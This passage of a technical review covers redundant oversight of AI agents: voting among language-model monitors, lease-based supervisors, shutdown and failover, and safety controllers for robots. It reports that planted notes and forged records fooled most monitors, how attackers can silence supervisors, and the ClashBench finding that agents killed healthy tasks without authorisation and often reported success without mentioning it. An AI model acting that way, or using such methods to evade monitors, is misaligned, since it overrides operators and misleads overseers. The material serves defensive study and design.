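The weighted vote was the best of the counting rules. It and the two-record rule each approved 0.1 per cent of frauds. The percentages include payments under deliberate attack, so they are not estimates of how many payments a company would lose on an ordinary day.

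However, the worst-case test failed. One planted note made ten of the twelve monitors reject at least half of the correct payments it targeted. The other two read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make both approve a fraud. This is the same situation as with A, B and C, so no rule for those twelve monitors could withstand every attack in the tests. Zanolini reports this as a negative result, as the plan required.

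Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks tested. It was an ordinary program that compares the payment with the accounting record and ignores persuasive text. Hiding the agent's justification from the monitors also removed nearly all the effect of the blocking notes. Zanolini concedes that if every record were a table with matching fields, three such programs checking three independent records would make AI monitors unnecessary. Language models are useful where a monitor has to read an email or judge whether a change to a program makes sense.

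These results come from a single author and one invented payment task, and an attacker who forges two records can still defeat the rule. The finding suggests that a second monitor adds more protection if it reads different evidence than if it is a copy of the first. The designer also has to consider crashes that happen during attacks. If the comparison program is down when the attacker uses the note that fooled ten monitors, only the invoice readers are left, and the gateway blocks the payment. A spare copy of the comparison program would prevent this.

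### Voting when a monitor may lie

A compromised monitor can send "allow" to one gateway and "block" to another, whereas a crashed one sends nothing. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way. deVadoss and Artzt propose running several AI models in parallel and making them agree through a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol. To tolerate *f* Byzantine components, the protocol needs at least 3*f* + 1 components in total, and at least 2*f* + 1 must agree on each decision.

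The numbers follow from two requirements. The *f* faulty monitors may never answer, so the gateway can't insist on more than 2*f* + 1 answers out of 3*f* + 1. And any two groups of 2*f* + 1 share at least *f* + 1 members, because

2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

At most *f* of these shared members are faulty, so at least one is honest and gives both gateways the same verdict. Two gateways therefore cannot collect enough votes for opposite decisions.

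Fewer monitors are enough when there is one gateway and the question is factual, such as whether an amount matches an order. All honest monitors eventually give the same answer, so a group of three can tolerate one faulty member if the gateway waits for two matching verdicts. Zanolini shows that the larger number is necessary when several gateways must agree on a matter of judgement, such as whether an email is appropriate, or when an agent can show different versions of an action to different monitors.

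Suppose two honest monitors disagree about an email, and a third, compromised monitor sends "allow" to gateway 1 and "block" to gateway 2. Each gateway has two matching verdicts out of three, so gateway 1 sends the email and gateway 2 refuses. With four monitors, one of them compromised, and three matching verdicts required, the gateways can't reach opposite decisions, because that would need two honest monitors on each side and there are only three.

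The number of monitors that must agree before the system acts depends on how many monitors there are. In an example with five modules and one possible fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once three or four have agreed. Keeping several gateways consistent would require four rather than three, because two groups of three may share only one module, which could be the faulty one.

If no more than *f* monitors are faulty, the protocol guarantees agreement but not a correct verdict. Suppose four monitors each wrongly allow 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of them allow the same harmful action about once in 2,000 cases. If 1 per cent of harmful actions exploit a weakness that all four share, this happens at least once in 100 cases. Four copies of one model may share the weaknesses that cause most of their mistakes.

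deVadoss and Artzt recognise this danger and recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. Zanolini's results suggest that this helps against planted instructions, which some models obey and others ignore, but not against forged evidence. In that study, monitors built on different models failed together when they read the same forged record. The basic design that deVadoss and Artzt propose gives every model identical inputs, which leaves all of them exposed to one forgery. Their example of a self-driving car is stronger in this respect, because its modules can use different sensors.

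Gateways can reach different decisions even when the vote is correct. One gateway may have three approvals while another is still waiting for the third at its deadline and refuses the action. If the monitors sign their verdicts, the first gateway can forward them to the second as proof. Both gateways then hold a valid approval for the same action, so they still need a shared record or an idempotency key to ensure it happens only once.

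## Supervisors that can pause, resume or stop AI agents

A monitor's verdict affects one action, while a supervisor's order stays in force until someone changes it. A supervisor can stop an agent by sending an order, but this fails if the supervisor has crashed or the message gets lost. Alternatively, the agent can be set to run only while the supervisor keeps renewing its permission. If the supervisor crashes, the agent then stops instead of running unsupervised, but a false alarm also stops it. Several designs published in 2026 work this way.

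### Permission to run on a supercomputer

Enclawed is software for running AI agents on supercomputers, where one command can commit thousands of hours of computing. Metere (2026) describes it in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, a preprint from the company that makes it. A supercomputer job runs many parallel processes, called ranks, and a rank can be part of a simulation or an AI agent. Enclawed places a small supervisor beside every rank, and a group of at least two coordinators decides which ranks may run. In a full deployment, each machine also has a plug-in device that holds a secret key, signs messages with it and reports any tampering.

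The system works as follows:

1. The supervisor sends a heartbeat, once a second in the tests. It contains the rank's identity, a number that rises with every heartbeat, the current epoch and the device's status, and the device signs it.
2. If the device reports no tampering, a coordinator proposes a lease for the rank. The lease takes effect once enough coordinators have signed it into a shared record, to which they add about once a second.
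3. The supervisor counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so the rank gives up before any coordinator thinks it must.
4. Ten times a second, the supervisor checks the lease. If the lease has lapsed, the supervisor pauses the rank, and if a new lease arrives, it resumes the rank.
5. The supervisor kills the rank if the coordinators evict it or the device reports tampering. It also does so if the shared record shuts down, for instance because fewer than two coordinators would remain.

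No coordinator is primary. Any coordinator can propose a lease, but none can grant one alone, so two authorities cannot arise if one coordinator wrongly suspects that another has failed. With two or three coordinators, all must sign, so a single crash pauses the whole job. With four, three must sign, and the job can continue after one crash. With seven, five must sign, and the job can continue after two crashes.

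In Enclawed, a rank pauses when its lease lapses. If it still has not renewed after a longer period, by default two lease lengths, the coordinators evict it, and it can never rejoin under the same identity. They measure this period in additions to the shared record instead of seconds. When too many coordinators are down, the record stops growing, so every rank pauses but none is evicted.

A ten-second lease outlasts the five-second stall in the earlier examples, but a 30-second stall would cause the rank to be permanently evicted even though it had never been faulty.

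A pause also requires a working supervisor. If the supervisor freezes while its rank keeps running, the coordinators stop renewing the lease, but nothing pauses the rank. A program can guard against this by checking with the supervisor before each irreversible step, such as writing its results, and stopping if it gets no response. Metere acknowledges that anyone who controls the job's account can stop the supervisor, and notes that a site can run the supervisor under a separate account. For an agent that acts through a gateway, the lease check works better at the gateway, which can block actions without reaching the agent.

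### What Enclawed costs and how it behaved in tests

Metere measured how much time supervision added to a simulation with 16 ranks, running it three times with supervision and three times without. The calculation itself took 12.45 seconds with supervision and 12.49 without, a difference within the normal variation. Starting and ending the job took 2.7 seconds longer with supervision. On a graphics processor, supervision added 3.4 seconds, which lengthened a six-second job by 55 per cent but would lengthen a one-hour job by less than 0.1 per cent.

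The table shows some of the faults and attacks that Metere tried on a running simulation with four coordinators and six-second leases.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| One coordinator killed | No rank paused |
| Two coordinators killed and restarted 14 seconds later | All 16 ranks paused after 3.2 seconds and resumed 1.3 seconds after the restart |
| One rank's device removed | That rank killed within 0.06 seconds, which ended the whole simulation |
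| Outsider resends 623 old heartbeats | No lease renewed |
| Outsider forges a tampering report about a healthy rank | Coordinators reject the report |
| Two coordinators refuse to sign the others' entries | All 16 ranks paused, nobody evicted |

In the last case, the coordinators had no evidence against any peer, because a coordinator that withholds its signature looks like one that has crashed. The job stayed paused until an operator could intervene.

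Metere repeated some of these tests with 16 AI agents, each of which launched its own simulation. With two of the four coordinators dead, all 16 agents and the four simulations then running paused within eight seconds. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. When one agent lost its device, the supervisor killed that agent and its simulation, and the other 15 continued.

Metere reports that every test passed in the final version. But the evidence comes from the vendor that supplies the device, and the tests ran on a single computer, so no real network connected the coordinators. Some tests simulated removing one rank's device by deleting a file. Metere names runs across many machines as the next experiment.

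### Healthy ranks that Enclawed stopped

The preprint also reports false alarms, which are more informative about redundancy than the successful tests. In one attempt, about 28 supervisors shared a device that could make about 20 signatures a second. In Enclawed, the epoch rises whenever the membership or the rules change, and every rise cancels all leases, so all the supervisors needed a signature at the same time. The software dropped requests that had waited longer than a second, and eight healthy ranks paused for about a second.

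Metere attributes this to the capacity of one device and recommends more devices for larger machines. The AWS outage had a similar cause, since so many servers needed new leases at once that the requests timed out. Designers should therefore test what happens when every lease needs renewal at once, as well as the ordinary load.

In an early version, 16 agents starting together each tried to take control of the one device. Their requests interfered with each other, the device's answers were lost, and all 16 agents halted although the device was genuine. Metere solved this by letting one process own the device and pass on requests from the others. If the owner exits, the agents pause and another process takes over.

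That arrangement then produced a false suspicion of its own when a process mistook the owner's busy connection point for one left behind by a dead process, and deleted it while the owner was still running. This happened during development, between helper processes on one machine, and Metere does not report that two owners then gave conflicting commands. Still, this is an observed case of AI oversight software mistaking a working component for a dead one.

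### Work that continues after a stop

Stopping an agent may not stop what it has started. In an early version of Enclawed, 15 simulation ranks kept running after their supervisors were killed, and pausing an agent did not pause the simulation it had launched. The supervisor now finds every process that descends from the agent. Before a kill, it freezes them all and searches again, so that none can start another process in the meantime.

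This works on one machine, but an agent may also have scheduled tasks elsewhere or delegated work to other agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the test environment record everything an agent starts or delegates, in a place the agent cannot change. It also warns that a program may be set to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The operator must disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first.

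*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator, an agent that directs other agents, pass on any shutdown order to them. A crashed orchestrator cannot pass on the order, so the agents should also have time limits after which they shut down by themselves. These limits have to be longer than a failover takes. If a backup orchestrator needs 20 seconds to take over and its agents shut down after 10, every failover ends their work.

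Some harm also continues after an agent is stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. In this scenario, the plants stay down after the agent is halted, and their capacity returns only over days.

### Who may stop an agent and who may resume it

In another scenario in *The Law of Stop*, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. A rule that only the current primary may stop the agent would be dangerous here. Where stopping is safe, many people and systems can have the power to stop an agent, because two stop orders do not contradict each other.

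Unlike pausing or stopping an agent, resuming it cancels someone else's decision. Only one supervisor at a time should have the right to resume, and the gateway should check that supervisor's epoch.

Whether an agent should resume automatically also depends on why it was paused. Enclawed resumes a rank automatically when its lease returns, which is reasonable because the rank was paused only for lost contact. But if a supervisor has paused the refund agent so that a member of staff can review a batch, the agent should not resume just because contact is restored. A single "paused" setting cannot represent both reasons. The gateway should instead keep a list of reasons and let the agent run only when the list is empty. When a heartbeat returns, the gateway would then remove "supervisor unreachable" but leave "batch under review".

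### Agents that displace a healthy task

An AI agent can make the same mistake as a backup that takes over too early. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 268 cases where a new task needed something that an existing task on the same computer already held, such as disk space, a network port or a lock on a file. The agents were technically able to end the existing task, but nobody had authorised them to do so.

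In 44.5 per cent of the runs, the agent completed the new task and the existing one failed. The rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In one case, an agent found that another process held a lock on a code repository. The agent said it would clear the lock and try again, then deleted the lock while the other process was still using it.

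These agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and in 68.5 per cent of those runs they deliberately interfered with the existing task. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful displacement only to 38.2 per cent. In 31.9 per cent of the displacements that the team audited, the agent reported success in its final answer without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it.

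Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The team ran most combinations of case and instruction once. A language model judged whether interference was deliberate, but its judgement was correct in 98 per cent of 50 cases that the team checked by hand. The displaced tasks were ordinary work, not supervisors, but an AI agent asked to restart a supervisor that seems to have failed faces a similar choice. If the supervisor is working but slow, the agent may end it to free its port.

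### A lease that depends on a health check

The second paper called *LeaseGuard*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), proposes a broker, a program between an agent and its tools that decides whether a new task may displace an old one. For each protected resource, the broker stores a lease that names the owner, the expiry time, a test of the owner's health and the conditions for sharing. These leases are unrelated to the Raft leases described earlier. Before the agent acts, the broker checks the owner's health. If the owner is healthy, the broker can limit the action, suggest an alternative or make the agent wait. The agent can displace a healthy owner only with a permit for that resource and action.

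Zhu and colleagues tested the broker on 60 new scenarios with two small language models. The table gives the combined results, where "Both tasks succeed" means that the agent completed the new task and the old one survived.

| Protection | Healthy task displaced without permission | Both tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to preserve existing work | 73.3% | 21.7% |
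| One request at a time per resource | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

Handling one request at a time made no difference, because it puts the requests in order but does not determine whether the next one may destroy what the previous owner is using. The list of forbidden operations protected the old task mainly by preventing the new one. LeaseGuard's decisions took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average, but asking the model to choose an alternative took one to three seconds.

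The result depends on judging the owner's health correctly. In one stress test, a healthy owner missed a renewal, and the broker, relying only on the expiry time, allowed the agent to displace the owner. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the broker needs reliable renewals or evidence that the owner has stopped. They also warn that a false "unhealthy" reading exposes a live owner to displacement, while an outdated "healthy" reading delays a legitimate takeover.

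These errors have the same cause as false suspicion between supervisors A and B. On one computer, the operating system can usually confirm that a process has ended, but a health check across a network has the same limits as a heartbeat.

LeaseGuard's rule weakens the lease for supervisors because a failed health check invalidates it immediately. If A failed a health check during its five-second stall, B could take over after a second or two, and A would resume with several seconds apparently left on its ten-second lease. A safer rule would let a health check delay a takeover after the lease expires but never allow one before then.

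### Old commands after a restart

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies leases to AI agents controlling lights, speakers and other devices in a home. A root agent receives the user's request and gives tasks to manager agents, each responsible for some of the devices. A manager can propose a change but needs a short lease from the root agent before a device will carry it out. The lease names the manager, the device, the permitted settings and the version of a shared record on which the decision was based.

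If a manager misses heartbeats for two consecutive intervals, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and sorts its tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. The root agent reissues a task in progress only if another working manager can do it and the current state allows a new lease. This avoids relying on the unresponsive manager's memory, but a task could still take effect twice if that manager had completed it and its confirmation was late.

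In one test, Zhan, Li and colleagues restarted a manager, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart, although the shared record had since changed. The root agent rejected the outdated commands in all five trials and the expired or invalid leases in all five, and it rejected no valid commands. Five trials on a home with about ten devices are very few, but the check only compares stored values, so it should behave consistently.

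The version number catches an error that epochs miss, such as supervisor B's mistaken "resume" in the first refund example. If B's command had also had to name the latest version of the record, and the record already contained A's pause, the gateway would have rejected the command as outdated. But an unrelated change could also make a valid command look outdated, so the version should cover only the part of the record that matters to the command.

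HearthNet has only one root agent, so a second root can't issue contradictory leases, but managers can't get new leases while the root is down. In a home, the lights then stay as they are, but an agent doing more dangerous work would need a preset state to fall back on.

### A network cut that halts every agent

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system that restricts an agent's outputs to actions its current policy permits. The paper describes agents that recommend medicine doses in hospitals. EHV checks outputs in a protected part of the computer's processor. Every 60 seconds, it must prove to an outside authority that its software and policy are valid. If more than 60 seconds pass without this proof, it denies every action until contact with the authority returns.

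The rule limits how long an agent can work under an outdated policy. Sharma calculates that 5,000 agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour, could take at most about 8,200 actions under an outdated policy within one epoch. A shorter epoch would reduce that number but would make agents stop after a shorter loss of contact.

Sharma concedes that anyone who can keep the network partitioned can halt every agent in the affected area, but accepts this drawback for high-risk uses. Sharma recommends several network routes to the authority and a replacement authority in another region. These measures make an outage less likely but cannot rule it out. The replacement must also have the latest policy, or a partition could leave it approving an old one.

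The timing of renewals also affects how long a network cut must last to halt an agent. If an agent renews its proof only when the 60 seconds are almost over, a cut at that moment halts it within a second or so. If it renews every 20 seconds, with each proof valid for 60 seconds, it keeps running through any cut shorter than about 40 seconds.

Little evidence supports the design so far. Sharma checked a small model with 324 distinct states and found no forbidden action, but the model did not include several agents acting at once. The paper reports no speed measurements on real hardware. Denying every action may also be unsafe if a patient depends on the agent, so a hospital would need staff or a simpler system ready to take over.

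### Deliberately caused false suspicion

An attacker can delay or block heartbeats to disrupt oversight, as in the attack on the network-switch witness. This does not require control of either supervisor, and the backup cannot tell the attack from a crash. The attacker's gain depends on how the system responds to missing heartbeats.

| Response to silence | What the attacker can gain | What limits the damage |
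|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | An unsupervised agent | Allowing only harmless actions without supervision |
| The agent stops | An outage | A safe preset state and independent network routes |
| The backup takes over | Two primaries, or one with old records | Majorities, leases, epochs and up-to-date copies |
| Staff switch off a system that keeps raising false alarms | Weaker oversight from then on | Investigating repeated alarms as possible attacks |

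Signatures prevent an outsider from sending heartbeats for a dead supervisor or reporting tampering on a healthy machine, as the Enclawed tests show, but they cannot get a blocked message delivered.

The supervised agent may also cause the supervisor's silence, perhaps by accident. If the two share a computer, a demanding task can leave the supervisor too little processor time to send heartbeats. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes designing monitoring that fails independently of the agent as a key challenge. Separate machines and network connections help, as do limits on the resources an agent can use.

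Designers can also remove most of the benefit of making a supervisor go silent by requiring any backup that takes over to keep all existing restrictions until it has the current record, so that a failover never gives the agent more freedom. This doesn't prevent outages, so an attacker who can cause them repeatedly may still persuade a company to loosen the rules, especially if each outage is expensive.

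Emergency orders need similar protection. Sharma lets authorised staff force an immediate policy check, but notes that false requests could overload the system. EHV therefore requires a signature and accepts at most one request per half-epoch (30 seconds). This limit can also delay the check for a second genuine emergency by up to 30 seconds.

### What laboratories do when monitoring raises an alarm

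AI laboratories monitor their own agents and training jobs, and OpenAI described several pauses in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long tasks after unwanted behaviour. It added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, and used the time partly to extend its monitoring.

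Fortune (2026) reports that under OpenAI's new procedures, automated tools should alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause. Pausing when unsure is the cautious choice, and a training run can usually continue later from a saved copy.

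This rule applies to alerts, and a crashed monitor sends none. It is unclear whether OpenAI or other laboratories pause a run when its monitor stops responding. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, monitoring of each token is now mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs and uses about 20 per cent more computing. "Mandatory" could mean that the run must stop whenever the monitor does, or only that staff must switch the monitor on at the start.

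More is known about how OpenAI resumed work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed paused jobs one by one, and that many had to wait for more secure environments. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. It is unclear who could approve a restart, whether that was one person or several, and what would have happened if two teams had disagreed.

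A laboratory could close the gap by treating a silent monitor as an alert. If the monitor went a set time without returning a correct verdict on a test case, the run would pause automatically, and only a named person or team could resume it. A limit of several minutes might be acceptable for training. An agent that can send emails or change live systems would need a much shorter limit, because it may take irreversible actions in those minutes.

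## Safety controllers for robots, vehicles and other learned control systems

Machines with learned controllers often carry a second, simpler controller that is already running and can take over within milliseconds. The machine would keep moving during a slower handover, whereas a gateway can hold a refund for ten seconds while a backup supervisor takes over.

### A learned controller with a trusted fallback

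The usual design is the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to a 1994 method for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, normally drives the machine. Nobody has proved it safe.
- A safety controller does something simpler, such as braking or holding a position, with methods that engineers can analyse.
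- A decision module checks the machine's state many times a second and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance because safety comes from checks during operation and does not depend on the learned controller being correct.

In a heartbeat pair, supervisor B has to guess whether A has stopped running. A decision module can mostly avoid that guess because it switches to the safety controller whether the neural network has crashed, is running late or is steering towards a wall.

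### The switching condition

The learned controller may stay in control only while the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from its present state. A robot half a metre from a wall and moving toward it at three metres a second has not hit anything yet, but it probably can't stop in time. The decision module must switch to the safety controller before the machine reaches such a state.

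For a robot driving towards a wall, the condition is a stopping distance:

*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *b* the braking deceleration and *T* the time between a fault and the start of braking. At 2 metres per second, with *b* at 2 metres per second squared and *T* at 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.2 metres before braking starts and 1 metre while braking, a total of 1.2 metres. If a longer timeout in the decision module raises *T* to 0.3 seconds, the total grows to 1.6 metres. The formula assumes constant speed during *T*, so if the learned controller could accelerate in that time, the designer must allow for the highest speed it could reach.

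Most machines need more than one number to describe their state. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each angle is changing. The safety controller can restore balance from only some of these states.

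Nobody can calculate the exact boundary between the two, so Nesti and colleagues estimated a region that should lie safely inside it. They combined the four numbers into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The safety controller takes over when the index reaches 1.

Strictly, the decision module should check where the pole will be one step later, because a single bad command could carry it past the true boundary before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because they lacked the computing time. They relied instead on the estimate being cautious, and report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the region in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state there from which the safety controller failed to recover the pendulum, though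 they acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee that none exists.

### A late network looks like a failed one

Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip. A hypervisor, which is a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, split the chip into two domains. The rich domain ran Linux and the neural network. The safe domain ran a real-time operating system, the safety controller and the decision module. Only the safe domain could read the sensors or drive the motor. The network wrote each command to a memory slot, which the safe domain then read.

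The decision module also checked whether that slot held a fresh command. The safe domain needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the full exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived about 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. A slightly slower answer would have counted as missing, although nothing had failed. Language-model monitors have the same problem, with response times measured in seconds.

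In this design, a false alarm cannot put two controllers in command. If the network's answer arrives after the switch, it stays in the slot and the safe domain ignores it. A gateway gives the same protection when it is the only route to an agent's tools.

The pendulum's safety controller also avoids the error that made supervisor B resume a paused agent. B acted on an outdated copy of A's record, but the safety controller needs no record because it calculates each command from the current sensor readings. This design is not always possible, since a car's fallback controller may need a record of a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van.

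False alarms still reduce performance. Suppose a robot's network must produce an output ten times a second and is late once in 10,000 outputs. The robot then falls back on its safety controller 3.6 times an hour on average. If each fallback is a full stop that a person must clear, nobody will use the robot for long. Waiting for two late outputs in a row would make fallbacks rarer, but the extra tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres to the stopping distance at 2 metres a second.

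### Dwell time and smooth handover

A decision module that switches too readily can make the machine oscillate. If the learned controller regains control as soon as the state is back inside the boundary, it may immediately push the state out again.

Rapid switching between two controllers can be dangerous even if each is stable alone. One may reduce the position error while speed builds up, and the other may reduce speed while the position error builds up. If the system switches away from each controller just when the quantity it allows to grow is largest, the errors grow.

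A minimum dwell time, the shortest period a controller must stay in charge, prevents this. Suppose each controller has its own measure of how far the machine is from balance and shrinks that measure by a factor of e^(−λ*t*) over *t* seconds. At a switch, the new controller's measure may be up to μ times the old one's. After a dwell time τ, the error has changed by a factor of at most

μe^(−λτ)

This is below 1 if τ > ln(μ)/λ. With μ = 4 and λ = 2 per second, each controller must stay in charge for at least 0.69 seconds.

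The calculation assumes that the learned controller also shrinks the error, which nobody has proved. Designers should therefore have the safety controller keep control for the minimum dwell time once it takes over, but they must never delay a switch to it.

Nesti and colleagues used two thresholds instead of a timer. The safety controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the pole's deviation at 0.1 is about a third of its deviation at 1 in the same direction. In one test, a person pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability, and the safety controller took over, restored the balance and returned control.

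The handover can cause a jolt if the two controllers issue different commands. A network might be steering 10 degrees left when the safety controller commands 2 degrees. The decision module can move gradually from one angle to the other, for instance over half a second. A safety controller that accumulates past errors should also start from values that match the current command, or its first output may jump.

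Blending the two controllers' commands delays the safety controller's full effect, so it suits the return to the learned controller better than an emergency. A mixture of two safe commands may also be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### The rover in the corridor

Nesti and colleagues also tested the design on a four-wheeled rover that had to drive through a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. A neural network set the speed and direction. The safe domain measured distances with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that updated ten times a second. It reacted in stages as the rover came closer to an obstacle:

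| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Clear | The network's commands pass unchanged |
| Outer | Speed limited to 1.5 metres a second |
| Middle | Speed limited to 1 metre a second |
| Inner | The rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network regains control |

The speed limits work as a partial takeover. A false alarm in the outer zones only slows the rover, and the more disruptive response occurs only in the inner zone.

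In one test, the rover drove towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres a second and stopped before hitting it. In another, somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safe domain triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A simulated attack then doubled the network's requested speeds. The rover weaved more, and the zones repeatedly limited its speed, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

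Concern about false alarms influenced the design of the side zones. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious margins would have caused many needless stops, so Nesti and colleagues made the zones smaller. They justified the smaller size by the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre a second. But that limit is part of the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it, so the justification no longer applied, although the rover completed that run.

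The evidence is a few demonstrations, with no count of repeated runs. Both controllers depended on the same LiDAR, so a faulty or spoofed scanner could feed wrong data to the network and the decision module at the same time. Three of the seven researchers have financial or employment ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

### When the decision module has a backup

The pendulum and the rover each run the neural network, the safety controller and a single decision module on one chip, so all three fail if the chip loses power. A small rover may then roll to a halt, but a driverless car needs a second computer with its own power supply. Adding that computer brings back the problem that two controllers could both be active at once.

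Suppose computers A and B each contain a decision module and a safety controller, and both can send commands to the brakes and steering. If A stalls and B takes over, A can still send an outdated command when it resumes.

Two healthy decision modules can also disagree. For example, each module might switch from the neural network to the safety controller when its instability index reaches 1, and switch back when the index falls below 0.1. Using two thresholds prevents a single module from oscillating between controllers. But if module A measures 0.99 and module B measures 1.01, A keeps the neural network in charge and B selects the safety controller. Even if their readings then converge, they continue to disagree until A's index reaches 1 or B's falls below 0.1.

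The modules can avoid this by sending each other their current mode and both switching to the safety controller as soon as either does. The switch is safe by design from any state inside the region. This rule produces more false alarms, because a false alarm in either module now switches both, and it fails if the link between them breaks.

The actuators, which are the motors and valves that move the machine, then need a rule of their own.

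| Rule | If one computer sends wrong commands | If one computer falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Obey one selected computer | The actuator obeys them until another computer takes over | The actuator has no commands until the takeover |
| Take the middle value of three | The result stays between the two healthy values | Two values remain, so the actuator needs another rule |
| Give braking priority | The vehicle may brake for no reason | The other computer's commands still work |
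| Give each computer its own motor | The two motors may work against each other | About half the force remains |

The motor's electronics can use fencing to accept commands only from the selected computer, by checking the epoch on each command. They can also reject commands older than, say, 50 milliseconds, including late ones from the selected computer. Using the middle value of the computers' commands protects against one wildly wrong command, but not against incompatible plans. If one computer steers left around an obstacle, another steers right and a third has not detected it, the middle value is straight ahead, into the obstacle.

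Each actuator in a vehicle may select separately which controller to follow. If a broken cable leaves controller A connected only to the steering and controller B only to the brakes, the steering may follow A while the brakes follow B. This combination may be unsafe even if either plan would have been safe alone. To prevent unsafe combinations, the actuators need a shared epoch, or the designers must test each one.

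### How fast a vehicle computer must take over

If a car's computer fails on a bend and the wheels straighten, after *t* seconds the car has drifted sideways by about (*vt*)²/(2*R*), where *v* is its speed and *R* is the radius of the bend. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it would start to leave its lane after about 0.9 seconds.

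| Takeover time | Distance travelled | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 1.5 metres | 2 millimetres |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 metres | 23 centimetres |
| 0.94 seconds | 28 metres | 80 centimetres, the edge of the lane |

Many process plants can tolerate a takeover time of half a second, but it would use more than a quarter of the car's margin. On a tighter bend or beside another vehicle, it might be too long. A three-second heartbeat timeout would exceed the car's margin. If the failed computer's last command was wrong, such as a sharp turn, the car has even less time.

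Vehicle designers can use short timeouts without often mistaking a working controller for a failed one if real-time operating systems and dedicated cables keep delays predictable. Many designs put the neural networks on one computer and the safety functions on another. Nesti and colleagues object that small robots may not have the space, weight allowance or power for the duplicate hardware. Running the neural networks and safety functions on a single chip saves space, weight and power but makes that chip a single point of failure.

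The fallback must also keep working after it takes over. A car that slows from 30 metres a second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. If the second computer fails during that time, the car has no backup.

### Why "stop" is not always safe

Failing closed must be defined more exactly for machines than for software agents, because stopping a machine is not always safe. Switching off the pendulum's motor makes the pole fall. A robot arm that stops while pressing a person against a table keeps pressing, and one that releases its grip may drop a heavy part on somebody's foot.

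*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes two gates that check the actions of robots that take their plans from a language model. A person digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. One gate checks every action against the mission, a separate gate checks that it is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both accept. In 240 attack trials, two language models followed a planted instruction 109 times, for instance by choosing the wrong object, and the first gate rejected all 109.

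Ordinary mission actions fail closed. If a signature is invalid, a mission has expired or the gate meets an error, the robot does not act. Chepuri and Srivastava make an exception for a small set of emergency actions that the operator may authorise in advance:

- stop moving
- release a dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help.

If the gate between a language model and a robot's motors crashes, the robot must never execute the model's raw command. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend making the gate a mandatory part of the path to the motors, so that a crash cannot let commands bypass it.

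The conditions matter because an attacker can also exploit an emergency action. A false warning that sends a delivery robot back to its base does no physical damage but ends the delivery. In an early test, the gate accepted an action in a return-to-base scenario because the policy left out the intended low-battery condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

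The paper reports no test of the emergency actions, and its experiments did not include a physical robot or a simulator. Two controllers may each choose a permitted emergency action and still conflict, because a robot cannot "stop moving" and "return to a safe position" at once. The policy needs an order of priority for each situation, and the actuators need a way to identify which controller may choose. The emergency actions must also run on a component that keeps working if the gate crashes, or the robot will lose them too.

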